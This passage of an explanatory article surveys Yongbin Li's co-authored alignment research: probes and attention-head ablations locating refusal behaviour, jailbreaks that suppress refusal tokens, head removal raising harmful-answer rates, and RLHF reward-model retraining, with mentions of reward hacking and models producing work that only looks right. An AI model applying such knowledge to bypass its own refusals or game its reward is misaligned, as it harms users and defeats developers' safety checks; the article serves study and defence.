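# Yongbin Li on how language models refuse harmful requests and how weak supervisors can train stronger models

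## Yongbin Li's career and the ideas his alignment papers use

Yongbin Li (李永彬) is an AI researcher at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, in the part that builds its Tongyi language models. Most of Li's work is on dialogue systems, coding tools and software agents, but between March 2024 and January 2025 Li was also the last author of four papers on alignment, the problem of getting an AI model to behave as people intend. Two of them are about how a model refuses a harmful request and which parts of the network the refusal depends on. The other two are about the judgements that developers train a model on, and how to keep those judgements reliable when the model changes or becomes more capable than whoever is judging it. The two subjects are connected because models learn to refuse through training, so how far anyone should trust a model's refusals depends on what the training changed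 inside the model and how good the training signal was.

### Who wrote the four papers

Hao Lang is the first author of the two papers on supervision. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) proposes a way to update a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, without collecting new human judgements. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) uses a strong model's arguments for opposite sides of a question to help train a weaker supervisor.

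Zhenhong Zhou is the first author of the two papers on refusal. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled small components of a model to find the ones that its refusals rely on. The attention-head paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, according to the computer-science bibliography DBLP. The debate paper was an oral presentation in the alignment track of AAAI 2025, another major machine-learning conference.

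Li is the last author on all four papers and a corresponding author on at least three, sharing that role with Junfeng Fang of the University of Science and Technology of China on the attention-head paper. In this field the last author is usually a senior researcher, often the one who runs the group, and the corresponding author answers questions about the paper afterwards. This is decent evidence that Li oversaw the work and stands behind it, but not that Li had the ideas or ran the experiments, which first authors more often do. The claims are joint ones, and Fei Huang, another Alibaba researcher, is also a co-author of all four papers.

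### From dialogue systems to Tongyi

According to Li's personal home page, Li graduated from Tsinghua University and works at Alibaba Tongyi. The earliest paper listed there, from 2019, is about classifying text from only a few examples. Li soon focused on conversational AI. In 2022, Li and colleagues published three versions of SPACE, a family of models for task-oriented dialogue, in which a system helps a user do something specific, such as make a booking.

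A second line of work was text-to-SQL, which turns questions in ordinary language into SQL, the language of database queries. One of these papers, Proton (2022), probed pre-trained language models for information about how the words of a question match the parts of a database. This seems similar in spirit to the later safety research by Zhou and colleagues, who looked inside models for information about harm two years later. By 2023, Li's work also included API-Bank, a benchmark for language models that use outside software tools, and a method for training models on rankings of human preferences, which is alignment work in the technical sense.

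Li's page does not mention DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, so it is hard to tell how much of this took place there. The name still appears in DAMO-ConvAI, the public repository where Lang and colleagues put the code for their reward-model paper.

Li gives no title for the current job but describes it as responsibility for the model technology in Tongyi Lingma (a coding assistant), Tongyi Xiaomi (customer service), Tongyi Xingchen (role-playing and personalised characters) and Tongyi Tingwu (an assistant for audio and video). Li does not list Alibaba's newer coding product, Qoder, which launched in August 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Qoder 1.0 to automate software development with AI agents* (2026). Qoder's president is Ding, who wrote *AI agents will transform digital productivity into a new form of production* (2026) under that title.

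Alibaba has also rearranged the organisation around Li several times. In March 2026 it moved Tongyi Lab into a new group, Alibaba Token Hub, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026). In April it turned the lab into a business unit under Zhou Jingren, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). Two months later it combined that unit with a lab from its e-commerce business to form Token Foundry, as Dou (2026) reported in *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit*. The newest entry on Li's page dates from February 2025, so the page doesn't show where Li sits in the new structure.

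There is no known talk or interview, in Chinese or English, in which Li discusses safety or alignment, so Li's views are known only through the papers. Neither the Chinese nor the English self-description on Li's home page mentions safety, but the Chinese one lists alignment by reinforcement learning, between reward models and "character models", as one of several techniques for building products. Recent work is consistent with this. The papers from 2026 on the ACL Anthology's author page, *Yongbin Li*, are mostly about agents, code and role-playing, and when they use alignment methods, it is often for those purposes. For example, one paper adjusts a reward model for role-play, where people's preferences are too ambiguous for the standard method to work well.

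### How a prompt becomes the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a reply, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each modify it. The models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that Zhou and colleagues first examined in their hidden-state paper have 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter models have 80. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. It mostly reflects the token itself in early layers and carries more of the context in later ones.

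Attention heads bring that context in. Each layer has many of them working in parallel, and each one decides which tokens to draw information from. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ for every token up to that point. The better the match, the more of that token's value vector $v_j$ the head copies across:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

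Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one. In the prompt "How do I build a bomb?", a head at the final question mark might give most of its weight to "bomb", which brings information about that word to the position just before the model's answer.

The prediction itself uses only the last token's hidden state after the last layer. Call it $o$. The model scores each token $v$ in its vocabulary by multiplying $o$ with a vector $w_v$ for that token, then converts the scores to probabilities:

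$$p(v \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\exp(o \cdot w_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(o \cdot w_u)}$$

Anything the model computes about a prompt must reach this last position before it can affect the reply. So when Zhou and colleagues look for signs that a model represents a request as harmful, they use only the hidden state at the last position in each layer.

### Pre-training and safety alignment

A language model gains nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model, called a base model, has been trained on a great deal of text about crime, weapons and ethics, but it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. If a prompt asks for a phishing email, the model will produce a likely continuation of the text, which may well be a phishing email.

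Safety alignment comes afterwards. Developers train the model further so that it turns down harmful requests and still answers ordinary ones. In the attention-head paper, Zhou and colleagues write the refusal half of this as a simple objective: for a harmful prompt $x$, adjust the parameters to minimise

$$-\log p(\text{refusal} \mid x),$$

where a refusal is typically a reply containing a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As a responsible AI assistant".

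This objective rewards the wording of a response, so a model could satisfy it by learning what harm is, by attaching a refusal to knowledge it already had, or by picking up a shallow reflex to certain phrasing. The two papers with Zhou as first author offer evidence about which of these happens. They report that base models already separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones in their hidden states, and that refusals in aligned models depend heavily on a few attention heads.

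The opening of a reply also matters, because a model writes one token at a time. It usually continues as it began, refusing after "I cannot" and helping after "Sure". Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, exploit this. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers succeeded more often by making agreeable openings more likely or by suppressing the tokens that start a refusal.

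"Safety" in these two papers therefore means only whether the model refuses harmful requests. It does not cover a model that gives bad advice by mistake or causes harm nobody asked for.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers want language models to give clear, useful answers as well as refuse harmful requests. Nobody can write a formula for a clear, useful answer, but people can pick the best of several. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, already used the basic method of training a reward model on human labels and then training the language model to score well on it.

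Lang and colleagues describe the version that later became standard. It starts from a pre-trained model that developers have fine-tuned on example instructions and answers, then follows three steps.

1. **Collect preferences.** The model writes two answers to the same instruction, and a person chooses the better one.
2. **Fit a reward model.** This is a second model, often a copy of the first with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For an instruction $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, meaning that the reward model gives an 88% chance that a person would prefer it.
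3. **Train the policy.** "Policy" is the name for the language model at this stage. It writes answers to new instructions, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average of $r(x, y)$ minus a penalty, $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which grows as the policy $\pi$ drifts away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is.

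The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what people want. Without it, the policy tends to find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. The reward model also learned from answers that the language model wrote before step 3. Step 3 changes how the language model writes, so the scores can become less accurate just as the policy comes to depend on them. The 2019 paper includes a variant that keeps collecting human labels and periodically retrains the reward model. That works, but Lang and colleagues object that it makes the system more complicated and harder to optimise, and their own method is meant to provide the same benefit without new labels.

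### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

All of this assumes that the person comparing two answers can tell which one is better. That is reasonable for a recipe or a short summary. A later paper, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), gives the example of a model that writes a billion lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check. The labels would then contain mistakes, and a model trained on them could learn those mistakes or learn to produce work that only looks right.

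One response is scalable oversight, which aims to improve the supervisor's judgements by giving it help, for instance from other AI models. Another is weak-to-strong generalization, in which the supervisor stays weak and researchers hope the strong model will do better than the labels it is trained on. If the model has already learned a task well in pre-training, imperfect labels may be enough to show which task is meant, and the model can then apply what it learned instead of copying the supervisor's errors. The two approaches are compatible, and the debate experiment by Lang and colleagues tries to combine them.

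Nobody can yet run the real experiment, with humans supervising a model that outclasses them across the board. Researchers use a stand-in that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which a small model plays the human:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new questions, and train a large model on those labels, errors included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out what it can do with perfect supervision. This is the strong ceiling.

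The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Lang and colleagues found that PGR can vary widely between tasks. When GPT-2, a small model from 2019, supervised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B on science questions, the supervisor reached 64.7% accuracy, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, a PGR of 46%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the same procedure gave a PGR of only 4%. An adjustment from Burns and colleagues, which gives weight to the student's own predictions during training, raised PGR to 61% on the science questions but pushed it below zero on BoolQ, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor.

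Their remedy is to use the weak labels only where the student needs them. They train the strong model to estimate the probability that it already knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the model learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this raised PGR to 65% on the science questions but only 15% on BoolQ, the best results among the methods they compared. The method also needs questions with known answers to train the model's estimates. Lang and colleagues took these from other datasets, and on the science questions the student beat plain fine-tuning with each of the three they tried. For a model well beyond its supervisors, people would still have to be able to check the answers to those questions, and the model's estimates would have to remain accurate on questions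 people cannot check.

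## Where safety behaviour sits inside a language model

In their two papers on refusal, Zhou and colleagues argue that a model becomes safe in two stages. During pre-training, it learns to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. Safety alignment then links that recognition to refusal. They also attribute much of this behaviour to a few attention heads. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that recognising harm is separate from refusing, and that alignment mainly builds the refusal. The claim about a few heads has less support, because other methods find different heads and often many more.

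### Reading harm from hidden states

In the hidden-state paper, from June 2024, Zhou and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that test what information a model's hidden states contain. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary between two groups of points, and a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. At each layer of the model, a probe classified a prompt as harmful or ordinary from the hidden state of its last token. The researchers sampled 500 prompts and held back 30% for testing. They used weak probes because a powerful classifier might itself learn to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. If a flat boundary is enough to separate the two groups, the model has already largely separated them in its hidden states.

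Before the first layer, accuracy was close to chance, as expected when the hidden state reflects only the last token, which is often the same in every prompt. Accuracy approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% within a few more. Base models gave about the same results as their aligned versions, across five model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pre-training.

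Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to see what alignment adds. This technique applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state at an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped there. In the middle layers of aligned models, harmful prompts produced words such as "sorry" and "cannot", while ordinary prompts produced words such as "sure" and "great". Base models produced formatting words such as "answer" for both. The researchers call the words in aligned models negative and positive emotions, but they mean only that a word leads towards a refusal or an answer.

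They measured how uniform these words are with Top-K Intermediate Consistency. Take a set of prompts and, for each one, list the $k$ tokens that the logit lens ranks highest at layer $l$. Then find the $k$ tokens that appear on the most lists, and let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the share of prompts whose list includes each of them. The layer's consistency is the average of these shares:

$$C_l = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k}{k}$$

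A score of 1 means that every prompt gives the same $k$ tokens. With $k = 5$, the average score over eight middle layers on harmful prompts was 0.81 for Llama-2-13b-chat and 0.25 for Vicuna-7b. Across seven aligned models, those with higher scores tended to answer a smaller share of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.516 for plain requests and −0.810 for jailbreaks.

With only seven models, a correlation has to be about 0.75 in size to reach significance at the 5% level, so only the jailbreak result passes. Even that result is weaker than it looks, because four of the models derive from Llama-2 and two are versions of Mistral-7B. The measure is also close to what it is supposed to explain, since a model that always refuses in the same phrases will probably have similar refusal words in its middle layers. Zhou and colleagues' intervention is better evidence that this stage matters.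 When they disturbed the middle-layer states directly, all seven models answered more harmful requests.

### Finding the heads that refusals depend on

In the attention-head paper, from October 2024, Zhou and colleagues gave each head a Safety Head Important Score (Ships), which compares the model's output with and without that head. For a harmful prompt $q$ and a head $h$,

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p_{-h}\big) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid q)\, \log \frac{p(v \mid q)}{p_{-h}(v \mid q)}$$

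where $p$ gives the usual probabilities for the next token $v$ and $p_{-h}$ gives them with the head disabled. The score is zero if the head makes no difference. It measures the size of a change but not its direction. However, an aligned model starts out very likely to refuse, so a large change usually makes refusal less likely. Zhou and colleagues checked this by having the altered models write full replies.

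Removing the highest-scoring attention head for each prompt raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7b-chat answered from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7b, the share rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Removing one fixed head for a whole set of prompts was nearly as effective in Llama-2-7b-chat, where the share rose by 0.58 and 0.63 on two datasets, but in Vicuna it rose by only 0.24 and 0.13. Most of Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 heads had a negligible effect when removed alone. Removing the important ones lowered the model's scores on ordinary question-answering tests only slightly, so a general breakdown does not explain the harmful answers.

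Two further results connect the heads to pre-training. Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b share a base model, and many of the same heads scored highest in both. Zhou and colleagues replaced an aligned model's attention weights with those of its base model, and it remained almost as safe as before.

The exact numbers call for some caution because they depend on the scoring method and the prompt. The attention-head paper counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "However" and "illegal". In the hidden-state paper, the same group had rejected this kind of scoring as very inaccurate and used GPT-4 as a judge instead. Phrase matching could overcount or undercount refusals, because a harmful answer with a disclaimer counts as a refusal and a confused reply may count as compliance, although Zhou and colleagues filtered out very short and repetitive replies. With Llama-2's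 official format and system prompt, the model answered no harmful requests before the intervention and a little over 30% afterwards, about half the headline figure.

### Does safety come from pre-training or alignment?

The probe experiments have a serious confound. All the harmful prompts came from three public benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote all the ordinary ones, so a probe could do well by detecting where a prompt came from. This is a real possibility, because Zhou and colleagues report in an appendix that the same probes could tell GPT-4's ordinary prompts from Claude's with about 95% accuracy. Claude's prompts were longer, at 14 tokens on average against 10, but Zhou and colleagues could not say whether length explained the result. With randomly assigned labels, accuracy was mostly near 50%, which suggests that the probes were not just memorising the data but detecting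 real differences between the prompts, some of which had nothing to do with harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found the same weakness in probes on newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, it never exceeded 44%. On familiar data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes. Wang and colleagues also rewrote harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a how-to question. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of them as harmful.

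A probe accuracy of 95% is therefore weak evidence that a model has a concept of harm. The model may still have one, because a probe uses whatever cue best separates its training data, even if the hidden states also contain a more meaningful one.

The argument has another gap, because a model need not use all the information in its hidden states. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this by identifying two directions, or patterns of change in a hidden state that correspond to a concept or behaviour. One was for harmfulness and the other for refusal. Shifting a model's states along the harmfulness direction led it to judge harmless requests as harmful, whereas shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the judgement. The change in the model's own judgement is much stronger evidence that it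 uses the information about harmfulness than a probe's accuracy is.

According to their online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness was clearest at the last token of the user's instruction, while refusal was clearest at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that chat models expect. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues probed only the last token of the input. With chat formatting, their probes on aligned models may therefore have detected a coming refusal as well as harm. This is less likely for base models, which have little tendency to refuse.

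Zhao and colleagues studied only aligned models, so their results don't show when models learn to recognise harm. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their aligned versions. Harm was already readable in the base models, and alignment did not consistently make it easier to read. But "refusal writing" increased in all 18 pairs. This is how much more a component raises the scores of refusal words, relative to compliance words, for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The increase was mainly in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the part of each layer that processes each token separately after attention has brought in the context. The final quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive refusal writing before alignment and 64% afterwards.

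An aligned model may have stayed safe when given its base model's attention weights because attention was already collecting the relevant information and alignment had made its most important changes elsewhere.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked how representations of moral content and refusal developed in OLMo-3, a model whose developer releases intermediate versions from training. The paper compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. After 1,000 training steps, the direction for moral content already had a similarity of 0.87 to its final pre-trained form, and this reached 0.999 by the end of pre-training. Alignment then rotated the direction once, reducing the similarity to 0.757, where it stayed. The refusal direction in the aligned model had a similarity of only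 0.155 to its closest equivalent in the base model, about twice what chance could plausibly produce. The base model therefore had a faint precursor of the refusal direction, which developed mostly during alignment.

Zhou and colleagues were therefore probably right about the order of events, even though their probes could not establish it. But "ethical concepts" may overstate what refusals rely on. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3 responds mainly to a narrow signal of harm, and that about three quarters of what drives it lies outside the model's representation of moral content. Refusals in Llama-3.1 drew on moral content much more broadly.

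The distinction between recognition and refusal also helps to explain jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues believe jailbreaks leave recognition of harm intact and disrupt only its link to refusal. Their evidence is that probes could separate jailbreaks from both plain harmful requests and ordinary ones. But jailbreaks often look unusual, so a probe could detect them even if the model had not recognised any harm. Zhao and colleagues found more direct support in certain jailbreaks, which reduced the refusal signal without reversing the model's judgement of harm. Weng and colleagues found that other jailbreaks, including the one that succeeded most often in their tests, weaken both the refusal signal and the recognition of harm. Strengthening the link, as the hidden-state paper recommended, should therefore help against some jailbreaks more than others. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that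 ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together and improves safety without reducing general ability.

### Does refusal depend on a few heads or many?

If removing an attention head makes refusals collapse, the model depends on that head in some way, but the head need not contain the safety behaviour. In the attention-head paper, silencing the highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7b-chat changed the share of harmful requests it answered by at most 0.03 across whole datasets. Large effects appeared only when heads stayed active but could no longer single out particular tokens. Zhou and colleagues infer that these heads extract safety-relevant information, and suggest that redundancy in the model can hide the loss of a silenced head. Alternatively, a disrupted head may pass misleading information to later layers and so do more damage than a silenced one. The two methods of disabling heads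 also identified almost entirely different heads as the most important.

Redundancy is a general problem for this kind of experiment. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models, notes that language models can partly compensate for a missing component. An attention head that seems unimportant when removed alone may therefore matter a great deal in combination with others.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, instead ranked heads by how strongly their output points in the refusal direction, and tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They agree that safety is concentrated in too few heads, but they identify more of them, such as 50 of the 1,024 heads in their Llama-3 example. The heads they found cluster in the middle and later layers, whereas those of Zhou and colleagues are mostly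 in early layers. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) places the most influential refusal heads of a reasoning model in the lower layers, closer to what Zhou and colleagues found.

The disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things. Ships can give a high score to an early head that collects information needed much later, while the ranking by Huang and colleagues favours heads that produce the refusal. If recognition happens early and the refusal is produced late, as Weng and colleagues found, both groups could be right about the heads they identified.

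Other estimates spread safety behaviour across more heads. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson traced 12% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution to the leading head, 45% to the top ten and 80% to the top 67. MLPs supplied another 38% of what the model wrote at the point of decision. *First Token Matters* (2026) treats 200 heads as safety heads in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though the researchers chose that number as a cut-off.

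Researchers also disagree about how hidden states represent refusal. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction controls it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) instead found whole regions of directions, called cones, with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Both views are compatible with particular attention heads being important, since many components can write to the same direction and one component can write to several.

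Training can change how many attention heads a model's safety behaviour depends on. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on refusals to 256 harmful requests while randomly switching off half of the attention heads at each step, so that no small group could become essential. They also trained on ordinary requests with every head switched on, to preserve the models' usefulness. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. Under four jailbreaks that had succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time, three of the models now gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time. The fourth, Qwen-2, still gave harmful answers 21% of the time under one of the jailbreaks.

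The models' general ability changed little. They also refused harmless questions that sound dangerous about as often as before, although that rate was already as high as 79% for Llama-2. The main comparison is with the original models, so it doesn't separate the effect of switching off heads from that of extra safety training. Even so, the experiment suggests that models rely heavily on a few heads because of how developers usually train them, and that developers could avoid this.

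The 0.64 figure is therefore best read as specific to Llama-2-7b-chat, which was unusually vulnerable to losing a single head. Vicuna has the same base model, but removing one fixed head affected it far less.

### Tests on newer models

Zhou and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and ran most of their attention-head experiments on two 7-billion-parameter models. The wider theory has since passed tests on newer open models, including some that reason at length before answering. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, Weng and colleagues found that harm stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but strong refusal writing appeared only where the answer began.

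The 2024 papers could not cover the role of reasoning in refusals. Reblitz-Richardson found that changing the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could turn refusals into compliance and compliance into refusals, although these tests involved only 10 and 7 requests. In a model like this, both the written reasoning and the internal response to the prompt can affect a refusal.

The more specific findings, the single-head result and the correlations with Top-K Intermediate Consistency, come from older models and have no known replication on current ones. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on the leading commercial models because the weights are private.

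## Keeping a reward model accurate as the language model changes

In standard RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while training changes the policy's answers. Lang and colleagues took up this problem in March 2024. The answers can change substantially. In AlpacaFarm, a public framework for simulating RLHF experiments, reinforcement learning more than doubled the average answer length from 278 characters.

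If the reward model's training data contain few long answers, its scores for them may be unreliable. The policy's score can then keep rising while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why even unlimited preference data from the original model may fail to produce the best policy. A reward model only approximates human preferences, and training finds the best approximation for the answers in its data. Once the policy writes different answers, a different approximation would be better.

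Instead of collecting new human labels, Lang and colleagues repair the reward model with the policy's own answers.

### How RLP retrains the reward model

Their method is Reward Learning on Policy (RLP). The first three of its five steps are those of ordinary RLHF, with a dataset $D$ of human preferences and with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the policy. RLP then adds two more:

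4. Sample answers from this policy to unlabelled instructions, and use them together with $D$ to retrain the reward model.
5. Return to the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and train a new policy against the retrained reward model.

The retraining in step 4 minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\sim\, D \cup \hat{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_M$$

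The first part is the usual preference loss, computed on synthetic pairs $\hat{D}$ as well as human ones. The second part, $\mathcal{L}_M$, uses the policy's answers without ranking them. Lang and colleagues tested the two additions separately.

RLP-UML, for unsupervised multi-view learning, has no synthetic pairs and sets $\lambda$ to 0.5. It takes two answers to the same instruction, converts them into internal representations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and computes

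$$\mathcal{L}_M = -I(z_1; z_2) + D_{\mathrm{SKL}}$$

Here $I$ is the information the two representations share, and $D_{\mathrm{SKL}}$ measures how far apart they are. Minimising the loss keeps what the answers have in common and discards the rest, which Lang and colleagues regard as superficial. This seems risky for a reward model, because two answers to the same question usually share a topic and may differ mainly in quality. The human preference pairs have to keep the reward model sensitive to that difference.

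RLP-SPG (SPG stands for synthetic preference generation) sets $\lambda$ to zero and creates new preference pairs. The policy generates ten answers to each instruction, and a smaller language model groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The confidence score is the largest group's share of the ten answers.

Suppose the instruction is to explain why the sky is blue, and six of ten answers give the same explanation while the other four give different ones. The confidence is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so RLP-SPG keeps the instruction. It uses the answer among the six that the old reward model scores highest as the preferred answer, and picks the rejected answer at random from the other four. If the largest group had only four answers, RLP-SPG would skip the instruction. It would also get no pair if all ten agreed, since there would be no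 answer to reject.

### Results against standard RLHF

Lang and colleagues ran the experiments on LLaMA-7B, with 10,000 instructions for preference data and 20,000 unlabelled ones. They measured win rates, the percentage of questions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Language models supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements in the simulated tests, and people supplied both in the human test.

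| Test | Questions | PPO | RLP-UML | RLP-SPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm, simulated | 805 | 46.8 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | 805 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| LLMBar, simulated | 100 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Vicuna, simulated | 80 | 57.5 | 61.3 | 62.5 |

These gains are small compared with the sampling error. A win rate near 50% on 805 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 805}$, or about 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. RLP-SPG's gain of 3.4 points in the simulated evaluation is about 1.4 standard errors, and its gain of 2.3 points in the human evaluation is less than one. The methods answered the same questions, which often makes a comparison more precise, but checking this would require question-by-question results.

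The smaller tests add little evidence. RLP-SPG's lead on Vicuna is four questions out of 80, and AlpacaFarm already includes questions from the Vicuna set. Lang and colleagues also took the PPO results on AlpacaFarm from the original AlpacaFarm paper, so chance differences between training runs, and perhaps between groups of human judges, could explain some of the gap. A small improvement still seems more likely than none, since RLP-SPG beat PPO in every comparison.

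Lang and colleagues' explanation for the improvement is less certain. They infer from the better win rates that the retrained reward model scores the policy's answers more accurately, but they do not report whether it does. One of their own comparisons suggests that the grouping step may not be the main cause. When they retrained the reward model on pairs of new policy answers ranked by the old reward model, without using agreement, the AlpacaFarm win rate was 48.9%, which is 2.1 points of the 3.4-point improvement.

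### Does agreement among answers indicate quality?

RLP-SPG relies on self-consistency, the assumption that the answer a model gives most often is probably its best one. This is plausible for questions with one right answer, because there are many possible wrong answers and mistakes tend to differ. But a model may also have learned a common misconception and repeat it in eight answers out of ten. RLP-SPG would then mark the misconception as the preferred answer with a confidence of 0.8, might reject a correct answer, and would train the next policy accordingly. The threshold would not prevent this, because it removes instructions on which the model's answers vary, and here most of them agree.

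Lang and colleagues checked the synthetic preferences against AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator, which is a set of prompted language models. Guessing would match the annotator about 50% of the time. RLP-SPG matched it 59% of the time with the threshold and 55% without. The old reward model, ranking just two answers, matched it 56% of the time, so without the threshold, RLP-SPG was no better than the old reward model. When the policy judged its own pairs, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), its judgments matched 52% of the time, and the resulting model did slightly worse than ordinary PPO.

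The threshold seems to help, but it also changes which instructions are tested. RLP-SPG accepted a request for synonyms of "tenacious" (confidence 0.7) and rejected a request for a suitable fruit for a fruit salad (confidence 0.2). Some of the extra accuracy may come from keeping instructions whose answers are easier to compare. Scoring the old reward model on only the accepted instructions would show how much, but Lang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

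Length is another possible explanation. The preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, and language-model judges often favour longer answers. The old reward model chooses the winner within the largest group, so its biases can carry over to its replacement. If the old model overrates long answers, RLP-SPG could preserve part of the problem it is meant to fix.

The method limits the damage by keeping the human preferences in the training data, retraining only once, and starting the new policy from the model before reinforcement learning. RLP-SPG also scored 37.3 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 36.9 for PPO, so there was no obvious loss of knowledge. The threshold is best seen as a way to filter out instructions with no clear answer. The reward model therefore gets no new synthetic pairs for most creative or subjective requests, even though a simple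 check for correctness can't easily replace it there.

### The group's later reward models

Li's later papers with other colleagues deal more directly with such requests. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, asked GPT-3.5 for different types of feedback depending on how uncertain the model was about its answer. They requested a critique for the most certain third of prompts, a rewritten answer for the middle third and a choice between two answers for the least certain third. Unlike RLP-SPG, which skips uncertain prompts, this method gets an outside judgement on them. GPT-4 gave Vicuna-7B's answers an average score of 3.96 after PPO training with this method, compared with 3.83 for preference feedback alone. The journal received the paper in December 2023, so the method is a parallel approach, not a response to RLP.

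In role-playing, even experts may disagree about which reply is better. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, changed the preference loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - M\big), \qquad M = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w)$$

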